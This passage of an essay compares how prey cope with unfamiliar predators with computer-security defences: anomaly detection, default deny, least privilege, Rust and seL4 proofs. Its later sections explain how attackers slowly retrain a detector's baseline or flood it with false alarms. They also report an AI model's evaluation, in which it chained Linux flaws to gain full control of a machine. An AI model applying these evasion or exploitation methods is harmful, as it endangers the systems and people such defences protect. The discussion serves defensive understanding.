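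The animals' existing wariness is more informative. All the introduced predators in these experiments had lived with their prey for less than 200 years, yet the prey responded to them about as strongly as to native predators. A mammal with a generation of a year or more would have gone through fewer than 200 generations in that time. Wallach and colleagues suggest that the prey had learned and adapted before the experiments began.

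Other prey seem to evolve defences more slowly. Frank and colleagues describe Pacific island skinks that respond to the smell of Pacific rats, which they have lived with for thousands of years, but not to the smell of ship rats or cats, which arrived later. The 200-generation estimate is some evidence that adaptation is often slow, but a poor guide to how long a given species will take.

### Mussels and black snakes

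Prey can get better at defending themselves because individuals learn, because they grow differently when predators are near, or because the population changes genetically. All three can look the same in the field. To tell them apart, researchers can run a common-garden experiment, in which they raise the young of exposed and unexposed populations in the same surroundings. If the young still differ, the difference is probably inherited.

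Blue mussels grow thicker shells when they detect certain crabs in the water. Freeman and Byers (2006) exposed New England mussels to chemical cues from the Asian shore crab, which had invaded the southern part of the region but not the north. Southern mussels thickened their shells and northern mussels did not, although both thickened them in response to a crab that had lived in the region much longer.

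Freeman and Byers concluded that the result was consistent with evolution within 15 years of the crab's arrival. The thickening is growth within one mussel's lifetime, but the range of crabs that trigger it may have evolved. This would be a smaller step than evolving a new defence, which may explain the speed. However, mussels from an invaded shore may have met the crab before the experiment, which could account for some of the difference.

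The case for genetic change is stronger in Australian black snakes, which can die from eating a cane toad. Phillips and Shine (2006) found that snakes from areas with toads were more resistant to the poison and less willing to eat toads than snakes from areas without them. In their experiments, inexperienced snakes did not learn to avoid toxic prey, and repeated small doses of poison did not make them more resistant, so evolution is the best explanation. The change took fewer than 23 snake generations, since toads arrived only in 1935.

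### Bettongs that lived with cats

In *Addressing prey naivety in native mammals by accelerating selection for antipredator traits*, Moseby, Van der Weyde and colleagues report a five-year experiment at Arid Recovery, a fenced reserve in South Australia. In 2014 they moved 353 burrowing bettongs into a 24-square-kilometre paddock and added cats within a few months. They compared these animals and their descendants with bettongs in a cat-free paddock.

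According to the studies Wallach and colleagues cite, the exposed bettongs were warier within 18 months, and larger and faster within four years. After several years, they fled from an approaching person at about twice the distance that unexposed bettongs did. Their hind feet also grew longer relative to those of the unexposed population.

To find out whether natural selection was responsible, Moseby and colleagues compared the bettongs that survived with those that did not. In the first years, animals with longer hind feet and longer heads survived better in the paddock with cats. Neither trait made a difference in the other paddock.

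The team also ran a common-garden experiment in an eight-hectare pen without cats. The eight young of exposed mothers grew hind feet about 2.6 mm longer than those of the 13 young of unexposed mothers, but their heads were not longer. Foot length therefore seems to be at least partly inherited, although a mother's experience can sometimes affect her young without any genetic change.

The evidence doesn't show whether the bettongs' wariness evolved or was learned. In 2024 Moseby reported that some behavioural differences, such as fewer alarm calls among bettongs that had lived with cats, lasted up to seven months after they were separated from the cats, which was as long as the tests continued. These bettongs differed from the others more reliably when researchers used a strong sign of danger, such as a model cat, than in ordinary situations. Most of the tests used the bettongs that had lived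 with cats, not their young, so memory could explain the results as well as inheritance could.

The two paddocks also differed in crowding. Without predators, bettongs became so numerous that they ran short of food. During the drought of 2018, 82% of the radio-collared animals in that paddock died in under five months, apparently of starvation, compared with 15% in the paddock with cats. Smaller animals need less food, so crowding may have favoured them in one paddock while cats favoured larger ones in the other. Cats may therefore account for only part of the difference in size.

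### The race between adaptation and extinction

A population that meets a new predator shrinks while its defences are poor. If natural selection improves them fast enough, the decline slows, stops and reverses, and a graph of the population's size over time looks like a U. The danger is greatest at the bottom of the U, where so few animals remain that a drought or a bad breeding season can wipe them out. Gomulkiewicz and Holt (1995) modelled this process for populations facing any sudden change in their environment, and found that evolution is likely to save a population only if it starts out large and is not too badly adapted to the new conditions.

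A shrinking population may have little time. If a population of 10,000 shrinks by 20% each generation, after counting births, it falls below 100 in about 21 generations, long before the 200 that Anton and colleagues estimated. For 100 animals to remain after 200 generations, the average net loss would have to stay under about 2.3% per generation.

In practice the loss should fall as the prey adapt. In the table, it is assumed to fall by a fixed number of percentage points each generation until the population stops shrinking.

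| Starting population | Loss in first generation | Improvement per generation | Lowest population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 1 point | about 1,040 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 0.5 points | about 120 |
| 500 | 20% | 1 point | about 50 |
| 10,000 | 40% | 1 point | none left |

In the first row, the prey adapt within 20 generations and about a tenth of them remain. When they adapt half as fast, only 120 remain. The population of 500 adapts as fast as the one in the first row, but it shrinks to 50 and could easily die out by chance. When the initial loss is 40%, the defences improve at the same rate, but the last animal dies before they are good enough.

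### Using a few predators to buy time

People can improve the prey's chances by limiting the number of predators. In 2015 Moseby and colleagues proposed putting a single sterilised, radio-collared predator into a fenced reserve or onto an island where prey are plentiful. Managers would keep a separate prey population nearby as insurance, and remove the predator if too many prey died. The prey could learn from real attacks, and natural selection would favour whatever traits helped them survive, including ones that people would not think to select.

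Fewer predators also mean weaker selection, so the prey may adapt more slowly, but the plan can still leave more prey alive. Suppose a smaller number of predators halves both the first loss and the improvement per generation. The population of 10,000 then falls to about 3,370 instead of 1,040, and still stops shrinking after 20 generations. By then the prey can withstand only the smaller number of predators, so managers would have to add more in stages. Moseby and colleagues recommend adding predators gradually and testing the prey along the way.

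The bettong experiment also showed what can happen when the predators multiply. By May 2017, the paddock with cats held more than 1,000 bettongs. The cats bred too, and reached about two per square kilometre. Bettong tracks fell by about half late that year, and the researchers removed most of the cats in early 2018. During the crash, they no longer found evidence that longer feet or heads improved survival. Too few bettongs may have survived for a reliable analysis, or the cats may have been killing almost any bettong they met, whatever its size. In the second case, the population was losing animals to the cats without adapting.

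Bannister, Letnic and colleagues (2021), in *Individual traits influence survival of a reintroduced marsupial only at low predator densities*, tested whether earlier exposure to cats helped bettongs survive elsewhere. In 2017, they released exposed and unexposed animals together into another paddock, where cat density was about the Australian average. They repeated the release in 2018, after removing most of those cats.

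| Release | Cats per square km | Exposed bettongs that survived | Unexposed bettongs that survived | Length of tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.41 | 3 of 19 | 1 of 20 | about 100 days |
| 2018 | 0.11 | 9 of 24 | 10 of 24 | about 250 days |

At least three years of living with cats made no measurable difference to the bettongs' survival. The number of cats seems to have mattered far more. The chance of surviving the first 100 days was 10% in the first release and 96% in the second, when there were fewer cats, though conditions also differed in other ways between the two years. Deaths rose sharply after 200 days in the second release, so even the lower number of cats was probably too high for the bettongs to persist.

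Longer hind feet did improve survival in the second release. But foot length varied so much within each group that the exposed animals' small average advantage made little difference to the group's survival. With about 20 bettongs per group, Bannister and colleagues could also have missed a modest benefit. A less hopeful explanation is that the exposed bettongs recognised the cats and responded, but the cats caught them anyway, which would be level 3 naiveté.

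Three years is at most about four bettong generations, so 200 generations would take at least 150 years. The ancestors of these bettongs had spent some 7,000 years on islands without mammalian predators. Greater bilbies from the same paddock did survive better after release than bilbies with no experience of cats. Bannister and colleagues point out that wild bilbies still live alongside introduced predators in several places, whereas bettongs disappeared from the mainland. Controlled exposure may therefore work best for prey that already have a partly effective defence.

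### Why unused defences persist or disappear

Defences can take energy as well as feeding time, for example to maintain the muscles for a fast escape. In *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022) distinguish two things that can happen when the danger disappears. Under relaxed selection, a defence no longer helps but does no harm, so it declines only through chance and the slow build-up of mutations. Under reversed selection, the defence does harm, and animals without it leave more young.

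A defence can disappear much faster when the animals that have it leave fewer young. Suppose 90% of a population is wary, and each animal inherits its wariness, or lack of it, from one parent. If wary animals leave as many young as the others, about 90% of the population will still be wary after 13 generations, apart from the effects of chance and rare mutations. If they leave 10% fewer young, the share falls to 70%. If they leave 30% fewer, it falls to 8%.

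Some defensive behaviour persists long after the threat has declined or disappeared. California ground squirrels still react defensively to snakes in populations that have lived without them for 70,000 to 300,000 years, although these squirrels have lost some of their resistance to venom. When researchers moved guppies to a stream with few predators, the fish still schooled defensively after 16 years, or about 50 generations, although the males had evolved brighter colours. Rayner and colleagues suggest that behaviour often outlasts bodily defences because an animal can keep the ability without using it. A squirrel that never meets a snake uses almost no energy on its fear of snakes, whereas a physical defence may use energy every day.

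Northern quolls lost their wariness much faster. In 2003 conservationists moved some of these small marsupial carnivores to an Australian island with no cats or dingoes, to save them from cane toads. Jolly and colleagues (2018) found that after 13 generations the island quolls no longer avoided the smell of either predator. Mainland quolls avoided both smells, and so did their captive-born young, which had never met either predator. The wariness that the island quolls lost therefore seems to be inherited.

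Relaxed selection alone is unlikely to have caused this loss in 13 generations. Wary quolls may have been at a strong disadvantage because they fed less, or the founders of the island population may by chance have carried little of the trait. Wallach and colleagues cite research showing that other animals also reduce their defences quickly, within 20 generations on average, when they live in close contact with people, where some predators are scarcer.

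### Whether one remaining predator is enough

If the multipredator hypothesis is right, a single remaining predator might preserve a defence. In *What Need for Speed?*, Semegen, Fornberg and colleagues (2025) timed 526 Aegean wall lizards from 22 places in Greece on a racetrack. Lizards from islands with cats or stone martens ran 32% faster on average than lizards from islands without predators. Lizards that lived with only other predators, such as snakes or birds of prey, ran at intermediate speeds. The remaining predators therefore seem to preserve only part of the defence. However, only three of the islands had no predators, and inbreeding on small islands could also make lizards slower.

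Woylies, close relatives of the burrowing bettong, provide a comparison over years instead of millennia. Conservationists fenced off the Perup Sanctuary in Western Australia in 2010. Its woylies have since lived without mammalian predators, and their defensive traits declined steadily over 12 years. A second sanctuary, at Dryandra, keeps out foxes and cats but contains chuditch, native marsupial carnivores that weigh about as much as woylies and sometimes hunt woylies.

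In *Sustained predation pressure may prevent the loss of anti‐predator traits from havened populations*, Harrison, Phillips and colleagues (2024) compared the woylies in each sanctuary with those living outside it among foxes, cats and chuditch. At Perup, the fenced animals weighed 1,225 grams on average, against 1,440 grams outside. They also had shorter hind feet, struggled less when handled and left less food at feeding stations, whether or not these smelled of fox. At Dryandra, the fenced woylies were only slightly lighter than those outside, at 1,120 grams against 1,185, and behaved much the same.

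The chuditch may well have preserved the Dryandra woylies' defences, but conservationists established that sanctuary in 2016, so its animals had six fewer years to lose them. The study also compared only one sanctuary of each kind. Harrison and colleagues describe two ways a predator could preserve defences. It could give prey encounters to learn from and kill the least wary, and it could also keep the population small enough that competition for food does not favour small, unwary animals. Neither this comparison nor the one at Arid Recovery can separate the two, because in both places the predators may have changed the number of prey as well as which ones survived.

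## Caution towards anything new

Learning and natural selection improve a defence only after some animals have met the predator. Neophobia, the fear or avoidance of anything new, can protect an animal in the first encounter, because the animal only has to notice that something is unfamiliar and doesn't have to identify it correctly.

Researchers usually measure neophobia by how long an animal takes to approach food beside a strange object, or by how much less it moves when a strange smell enters its tank. Neither measures fear alone, since a hungry animal may approach something that frightens it.

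### How living with danger induces neophobia

A few days of danger can be enough to make an animal neophobic. *Living in a risky world* (Ferrari, McCormick and colleagues, 2015) reports that Brown and colleagues showed this in 2013 with young fish and tadpoles. Several times a day for four days, they exposed the animals to alarm cues from injured members of their own species. The animals then feared any new smell, while those that had lived in quiet water did not. Unlike the pupfish that learned to fear bass, these animals smelled no predator along with the cue, so they could learn only that they lived in a dangerous place.

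The effect also appears in animals whose ancestors have long been safe. Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues (2024) studied adult zebrafish from a laboratory stock many generations old in *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish*. They gave half the groups 15 doses of alarm cues over five days and the other half plain water. A day later, the fish that had smelled alarm cues moved less in a new tank and stayed nearer the bottom. They also reacted fearfully to the smell of rainbow trout, while the other fish reacted to it no differently than to water.

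An animal can be neophobic without having judged its surroundings to be dangerous. Crane and Ferrari (2017) report, in the supplementary material to *Patterns of predator neophobia*, that social isolation also induced neophobia, and that brain lesions induced it more strongly than either isolation or the risk of predators.

Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026), in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, argue that animals never perceive anything as completely new. In their model, the brain compares whatever it perceives with past experience, and the animal is afraid if the new thing is similar enough to something frightening. How much it fears new things depends on four factors:

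- how many bad experiences it has had, and how severe they were
- its inborn tendency to learn and generalise from them
- its inborn fears
- how often things that first frightened it turned out to be harmless.

Alarm cues would work through the first factor. The third may explain why domesticated rats and birds are less neophobic than wild ones, even when both grow up in the same captive conditions.

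*Living in a risky world* reports a result that seems to conflict with this model. Young damselfish that had just arrived on a coral reef reacted as strongly to almond extract as to the smell of a predator, though nothing that hunts them smells like almonds. The result does not refute the model, because a fish that generalises widely enough might fear any strange smell. If Dorfman and colleagues are right, neophobia does not protect animals against everything new, because they would not fear a new predator that mainly resembles harmless things. To a raccoon, a python may be such a predator.

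### Whether cautious prey survive better

*Background level of risk and the survival of predator-naive prey* (Ferrari, McCormick and colleagues, 2015) describes the best test, which took place in the wild. The team kept young reef fish under high or low risk, trained some of them to recognise predators, and compared how well they survived on a reef. Fish from high-risk conditions survived better, and so did trained fish. The two benefits added up, with no sign that either changed the size of the other. Caution helped even trained fish, so it did more than make up for missing knowledge.

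*Living in a risky world* also describes survival tests in outdoor pools. Groups of four damselfish spent 22 hours with either a lizardfish, which ambushes its prey, or a moonwrasse, which chases it. Fish that had lived with alarm cues for four days survived better against both predators, and the benefit seemed larger against the lizardfish. However, these fish had not only become neophobic but also begun to escape from a falling object about 60% faster, and the experiment cannot show which change improved their survival.

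These benefits depend on the defender receiving the warning. In *Habitat degradation disrupts neophobia in juvenile coral reef fish* (2017), damselfish on live coral became neophobic after smelling alarm cues, and survived at four times the rate of fish that were not neophobic. On degraded coral, the same cues did not make the fish neophobic, and many more died.

Experiments with tadpoles show that living with risk can also make prey easier to catch. *Embryonic background risk promotes the survival of tadpoles facing surface predators* (Crane, Chivers and Ferrari, 2018) followed up an earlier experiment with wood frogs in Alberta. In that experiment, researchers added water containing crushed tadpoles to the animals' containers twice a day, either for a few days before hatching or for about a week afterwards. They then put the tadpoles with one of four predators that none of them had met.

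| Predator | Time of exposure to risk | High-risk tadpoles | Low-risk tadpoles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow trout | Before hatching | 15% survived | 38% survived |
| Rainbow trout | After hatching | 22% survived | 41% survived |
| Crayfish | Before hatching | 62% survived | 87% survived |
| Crayfish | After hatching | 77% survived | 93% survived |
| Small diving beetle larva | Before hatching | 67% survived | 19% survived |
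| Large diving beetle larva | After hatching | First capture after 590 seconds | First capture after 391 seconds |

Early exposure to risk helped against both kinds of beetle larva but did harm against trout and crayfish. The direction of the effect is consistent, although the average of 590 seconds looks doubtful because the researchers stopped each of those trials after 600 seconds.

The predators differ in two ways that could explain this. Beetle larvae mostly wait for prey to come within reach, while trout and crayfish go after moving prey. The beetles are also native to the area, unlike the trout and crayfish, so the tadpoles may have inherited a response that suits only local predators.

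Crane and colleagues' follow-up favours the first explanation. They tested tadpoles against two more native predators, a spider that ambushes prey at the water's surface and the adult diving beetle. Tadpoles exposed to risk before hatching survived nearly twice as long as other tadpoles when kept with the spiders, but no longer when kept with the adult beetles. The beetles turned out to spend about half their time chasing prey. With only 13 predators of each kind, the study could have missed a small benefit against the beetles, but a response tuned to local predators should have helped against both.

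It is less clear what the tadpoles did differently. In the first experiment, those exposed to risk after hatching were 12% more active than the others. The researchers suggested that active tadpoles attract pursuers but swim past an ambusher before it can strike. Crane and colleagues suggest instead that risk makes tadpoles less active, which keeps them away from ambushers but makes them easy targets for pursuers. They mention unpublished data in which tadpoles exposed before hatching moved less. Both observations may be correct, because the exposure came at different ages. But early risk had the same effect on survival at both ages, so a simple change in activity probably cannot explain the results.

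The difference between ambush and pursuit isn't a general rule either, since the damselfish survived better against both. The tadpole results do show that a general warning still has to produce some particular behaviour, which can be wrong for the predator that arrives. Nobody measured the tadpoles' fear of new things during these trials, so neophobia itself may have had little to do with the deaths.

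### When it pays to flee from the unknown

Fleeing from something harmless may cost an animal a meal, while staying near a predator may cost it its life. Fleeing is the better choice when

p × L > C,

where p is the chance that the thing is dangerous, L is the loss that fleeing would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of fleeing.

Suppose an animal loses one meal by fleeing, and being caught is as bad as losing 500 meals. If fleeing always works, the animal should flee whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 500. In a stream where 1 in 100 unfamiliar things is dangerous, fleeing saves the equivalent of five meals on average and loses one. In a pond where only 1 in 5,000 is dangerous, fleeing saves a tenth of a meal, so the animal should stay and eat. So it makes sense for neophobia to depend on experience of danger.

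The animal can apply the rule without knowing anything about the predator. It needs only a rough estimate of how often new things have been dangerous, much as the warehouse owner could reserve some probability for an attack she could not describe. But that estimate is based on the past. Prey on an island without predators have correctly learned that new things are nearly always harmless, so when a predator arrives they are likely to be less neophobic than other prey, even though they need the caution more.

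L also depends on whether the response works. If fleeing saves the animal only one time in ten, L falls from 500 meals to 50, and fleeing is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 1 in 50. For the tadpoles that met a trout, L was in effect negative because their response to risk made them more likely to die, so it would not have been worthwhile however high they estimated the danger to be.

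### Anomaly detection in computer security

Anomaly detection is computer security's version of neophobia. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, contrasts it with signature detection, which looks for patterns that match known attacks and so has difficulty with unknown ones. Anomaly detection treats anything unusual for a particular user or computer as suspect. If someone used an accountant's login to copy engineering files at three in the morning, the system would raise an alarm, even if nobody had ever described that kind of theft. Early anomaly detectors learned what was normal by observing each user.

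Most unusual events are harmless, however, and attacks are rare. Axelsson explains the consequence with a medical example whose numbers work equally well for computers. Suppose 1 event in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector raises an alarm for 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless events. Out of a million events, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
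| Harmless events | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100. People tend to expect far more of the alarms from a "99% accurate" detector to be real, because they overlook how rare attacks are. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson's own figures for intrusion detection are worse. He imagined a small computer installation of the late 1990s that recorded a million log entries a day, about 20 of which came from intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it would have to limit false alarms to about 1 in 100,000 harmless entries for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Catching more intrusions hardly improves these shares, because harmless entries are so much more numerous.

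A detector can be worth having even when 99% of its alarms are false. Suppose an undetected attack costs 1,000 times as much as responding to an alarm. Responding to all 10,098 alarms would then cost 10,098 units and prevent losses of 99,000. Without the detector, the defender would have to respond to all million events to stop the same attacks, which would cost far more than it saved. An alarm raises the probability that an event is an attack from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, which is high enough to make responding worthwhile.

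This result assumes that the response stops the attack. If it stops only one attack in ten, it prevents losses of 9,900, slightly less than it costs. It also assumes that somebody responds to every alarm. A team with time to investigate 500 of the 10,098 alarms would find about five attacks.

People may also stop responding to alarms long before the arithmetic justifies it. Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations, mills and ships, which suggests that most would lose all faith in an alarm if half its warnings were false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes a middle course of responding according to set policies.

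The 99% detection rate is the least certain number in the calculation when the attack is new, because testers can measure a detector only on attacks they have thought of. The test may also be too easy in other ways. In an earlier version of the article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson questioned the low false-alarm rates in one evaluation because the developers had already worked with data very similar to the test data.

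### How caution wears off

Neophobia fades when nothing bad happens. The damselfish that reacted to almond extract no longer feared new smells after ten days in a safe tank. Four days of alarm cues could make such fish neophobic again, but the effect disappeared within a week. It lasted at least two weeks in fish exposed to the cues as soon as they reached the reef, which suggests that early experience matters most. Joyce, Demers and colleagues (2016), in *Risk-induced neophobia is constrained by ontogeny in juvenile convict cichlids*, likewise found that young cichlids were neophobic a day after exposure but not three weeks later, and they could not induce neophobia in adults. Thapa and colleagues did induce it in adult zebrafish, so the age limit does not hold for every species.

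Repeated danger can also dull an animal's fear, although *The propensity for re-triggered predation fear in a prey fish* notes that a new exposure may bring it back. Animals can reduce each other's fear too. *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* mentions house sparrows that learn from one another to be less neophobic, and rooks that overcome their fear in groups.

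Losing this fear is usually sensible, because a cautious animal misses opportunities. Feyten, Ramnarine and Brown (2023), in *Microhabitat conditions drive uncertainty of risk and shape neophobic responses*, put a harmless white plastic box containing fish food into 42 river pools in Trinidad, where wild guppies live with many predators. In about a fifth of the pools, no guppy entered the box within five minutes in any trial. Dorfman and colleagues note that animals in cities and at the edge of a spreading invasion are generally less neophobic than others of their species, possibly because bold animals do better where almost everything is new.

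Anomaly detectors cause a similar problem when they interrupt people doing legitimate but unusual work. An organisation that changes often will have more of these interruptions, and more reason to make its detector less sensitive.

### How an attacker can get past it

A defender who is cautious towards anything new can still miss an entirely new plan if every step in it looks familiar. Suppose a thief steals an employee's password and reads only the files that the employee usually reads, at the usual times. The detector would then raise an alarm for about 1% of these attacks, the same rate as for harmless events, so the chance of an attack after an alarm would still be 1 in 10,000.

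A patient attacker can also change what counts as normal. Axelsson warns that intruders may train an anomaly detector to accept their activity. If a detector raises an alarm when copying increases by 20% from one week to the next, a thief who copies 10% more each week will never trigger it. After 25 weeks, the thief will be copying almost 11 times as much as at the start. A detector that never updated its baseline would catch this, but it would raise more and more false alarms as people's work changed.

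Alarms can be useful to an attacker. Axelsson mentions old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. An attacker could also cause the false alarms. In the example above, adding 100,000 of them would raise the cost of responding to every alarm from 10,098 units to 110,098, while the losses prevented would still be 99,000. The defender would then do better to ignore the alarms, and the attacker could begin the real attack.

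The defender's best response is to treat the flood of alarms as a warning, since the flood is itself a departure from normal. This works only if the flood is sudden. An attacker who adds a few false alarms each week may persuade the defender that the detector is simply getting worse.

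## Barriers, refuges and reserves

Barriers and refuges limit what an attacker can reach, and reserves limit how much a single attack can destroy. All three can work even if the defender never recognises the attacker. For example, an attacker whose every step looks normal can get past a defender who watches for unusual events, but a wall will still stop an attack that has to go through it. But each of these defences depends on some assumption about what the attacker can do.

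### Islands and fenced reserves

Conservationists in Australia keep many threatened mammals in havens, which are islands or fenced areas without cats and foxes. According to the Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *Thirteen mammal extinctions prevented by havens, study* (2019), havens had prevented 13 extinctions. Woinarski and colleagues now count 140 havens, which cover 3,761 square kilometres and hold 250 populations of 27 highly vulnerable species. Forty are fenced sites on the mainland, up from the 17 the Hub counted at the end of 2017.

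Burrowing bettongs once lived across more than a million square kilometres of the mainland. Reintroductions there have succeeded only where managers had eradicated foxes and either eradicated cats or greatly reduced their numbers. Harrison and colleagues report that about 70% of more than 45 reintroductions of woylies have failed, probably because of predators.

From 2000 to 2017, populations of Australia's most threatened mammals grew by an average of 680% at sites where people controlled introduced predators effectively, and shrank by an average of 80% where they did not. The growth figure may exaggerate the benefit, because a new population that starts with a few animals can multiply quickly, but that would not explain the decline at the other sites.

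These havens protect animals from cats and foxes, but from other threats only by chance. The NESP Resilient Landscapes Hub (2026), a government-funded research programme, assessed 123 threatened frogs, reptiles, birds and other non-mammals at risk from introduced species. Only two live in the existing large fenced havens. The green and golden bell frog, for example, is harmed by a fungal disease and introduced fish, which a fox fence does not keep out. Havens can also make mammals less wary of predators, which makes a breach more dangerous.

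### How fences fail

*A review of predator exclusion fencing to create mainland islands in Hawaiʻi* (Young and VanderWerf, 2024) covers the 12 fences completed there between 2011 and 2023 to protect native birds. The mesh is too fine for a young mouse to get through, a hood along the top keeps animals from climbing over, and a buried skirt keeps them from digging under. The hood faces outwards, so cats trapped inside can climb out but not back in. At nine of 11 sites, the cats left this way.

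The designers did not need to predict a particular rat's behaviour. They assumed the attacker would be a land mammal at least as big as a young mouse and could not get through steel. They also had to assume that the steel would stay intact, which proved to be the weaker assumption.

Predators got in at every fence whose record was long enough to assess. The review found no cat incursions at fully enclosed fences, but rats did get in. At four enclosed sites that rats had not recolonised, the rate ranged from one incursion in seven years to nearly four a year. Where a fence ended at a cliff or shore, a rat got round or through it every 12 to 56 days.

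Many breaches required no new tactic from the animals. Acid in wet mud dissolved the skirt of one fence within a year, and pigs exposed the edge of another while rooting for food. At Kaʻena Point, rodents were using a drainage channel from the 1940s that builders thought was blocked. Managers found out only because cards that record animal tracks showed a cluster of activity there.

Young and VanderWerf cite research in which a new hole in a fence had a 99% chance of letting an animal in within 24 hours. Most managers inspected their fences about four times a year, so an animal would probably get through a new hole before they found it.

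Even a leaky fence can greatly improve nesting success. At Kaʻena Point, wedge-tailed shearwaters raised 0.29 young per nesting attempt before the fence went up and 0.50 after. At another site, 83% of Hawaiian stilt eggs hatched inside the fence, compared with 35% at a nearby wetland that relied on trapping. *Mammal-exclusion fencing improves the nesting success of an endangered native Hawaiian waterbird* estimates that such a fence becomes cheaper than trapping after 16 years and may last up to 25 years. Those savings depend on suitable materials. Galvanised mesh on the windward side of one Hawaiian fence failed within two years.

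Fences can also harm the animals they are meant to protect. Fine netting can entangle native snakes, according to *Determining the impacts of conservation fencing on woma pythons (Aspidites ramsayi)*.

### Burrows, cover and armour

A burrow protects an animal from any predator that is too large to enter and cannot quickly dig it out. It does not protect water voles from female mink, which are small enough to fit inside. A burrow also stays in one place, so a predator can wait beside it.

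Chen, Dawson and Fleming (2023), in *Housework or vigilance?*, used cameras to watch bilby burrows in Western Australia, where cats concentrate their hunting around the burrows. Bilbies maintain their burrows by clearing soil from the entrance, which leaves them exposed because they cannot see or hear well with their heads in the hole. They did not use their burrows noticeably less after a cat had visited, but for five days the share of their on-camera time spent clearing soil fell from 15% to about 5%.

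Dense cover helps against predators that hunt by sight or need room to run, but it should help less against a snake that follows scent through the undergrowth. Armour such as a shell or spines protects against jaws and claws up to a certain strength, but not against poison or disease.

Armour that an animal always carries works without the animal having to recognise its attacker, but mussels that thicken their shells only in response to familiar crabs will not do so for an unfamiliar crab. Even a defence that works against many attackers is of little use against an unfamiliar one if the animal must recognise the attacker first.

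### Default deny, least privilege and isolation

Computer security has a similar defence called default deny, a rule that blocks everything not expressly permitted. A server that accepts connections only from three named computers will refuse a fourth, even if nobody has thought of the attack it would make. A server that blocks only the computers on a list would accept the fourth unless it was listed.

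Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access it needs. Suppose a company has ten programs and ten databases. If every program can read every database, an attacker who takes over one program can read all ten. If each program can read only its own database, the attacker can read only one. The company does not need to know how the attacker took over the program for this limit to work.

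Both rules assume that the attacker cannot change the permissions or bypass the software that enforces them, and that the permitted actions are safe. But a payroll program must be able to pay people, so someone who controls it may be able to pay a thief. Permissions can also be unsafe together even if each is safe alone. If one program can read customer records and pass messages to another that can send email, an attacker may be able to use both to send the records out.

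Physical isolation goes further by disconnecting a computer from every network. This stops any attack that has to arrive over a network, but people still carry updates in and results out. Fence builders have the same difficulty with streams, which have to flow through the barrier. Managers in New Zealand had identified drainage channels as the most likely places for breaches, so builders in Hawaii planned most fences to avoid them. An organisation can likewise reduce the number of ways into an isolated computer, but it can rarely remove them all and still use the machine.

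### Languages that rule out a class of errors

Many attacks exploit programs that read or write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. Older languages such as C and C++ largely rely on programmers to prevent this. Memory-safe languages use rules and automatic checks to prevent such errors, whatever an attacker intended to do with them.

Google has been moving its Android phone software towards Rust, a memory-safe language. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's security flaws in 2025, for the first time. Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in C and C++.

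The comparison probably overstates the difference, since it relies on a single flaw in the Rust code and people have had longer to find flaws in the older code. But the difference is so large that the benefit is hard to doubt. Rust does not prevent other kinds of error, such as a badly designed login rule that the code implements correctly.

About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked "unsafe", which lets programmers do things that the language normally forbids, such as controlling hardware directly. The one potential flaw was in this unsafe code. Google fixed it before release, and on many devices a second defence would have stopped attackers from exploiting it. Android's memory manager places forbidden zones around large blocks of data, so the program would have crashed instead of silently overwriting something else.

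*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap. Anthropic's AI model found a memory error in a program that keeps different customers' virtual computers apart on one machine. The program was written in a memory-safe language, but the error was in one of its unsafe operations. The model could not turn the error into a working attack.

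Carlini and colleagues distinguish hard barriers from defences that mainly make an attack tedious. They expect the second kind to weaken, because AI models can get through tedious work quickly. Layering defences can still help. The model found flaws in Linux that an attacker could reach from another computer, but the system's other defences stopped it from exploiting any of them. When it started with an ordinary user's access, it combined two to four flaws to gain full control of the machine.

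### What a software proof covers

seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory. Its developers wrote a mathematical description of what it should do, and proved that the C code never does anything else. They also proved that a system with this behaviour, if correctly configured, prevents programs from reading or changing data without permission.

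The proof covers every sequence of requests that a program could make, so an attacker gains nothing by inventing one the developers never imagined. Testing can try only some of the possible inputs. Of all the defences here, the proof comes closest to working against any method of attack, although only within the mathematical model.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what lies outside that model:

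- The hardware works as described, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- Other devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.
- Secrets can leak only through the channels that the model includes.

The developers know that the last assumption is false. The guarantee that programs cannot read each other's secrets therefore applies only to the channels in the model, which do not include timing.

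### How timing attacks got around the model

A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Suppose a program that handles secrets and a spy program take turns on the same processor. The kernel prevents the spy from reading the other program's memory, but that program's activity changes what is in the cache, which changes how long the spy's own work takes. The spy may be able to infer something about the secrets from the timing.

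The spy can learn secrets from how long instructions take without breaking any rule in the proof. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that the traditional agreement between hardware and software specifies the results of instructions but not their speed. Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in 2018, exploited features that speed up processors and extracted secrets through differences in timing.

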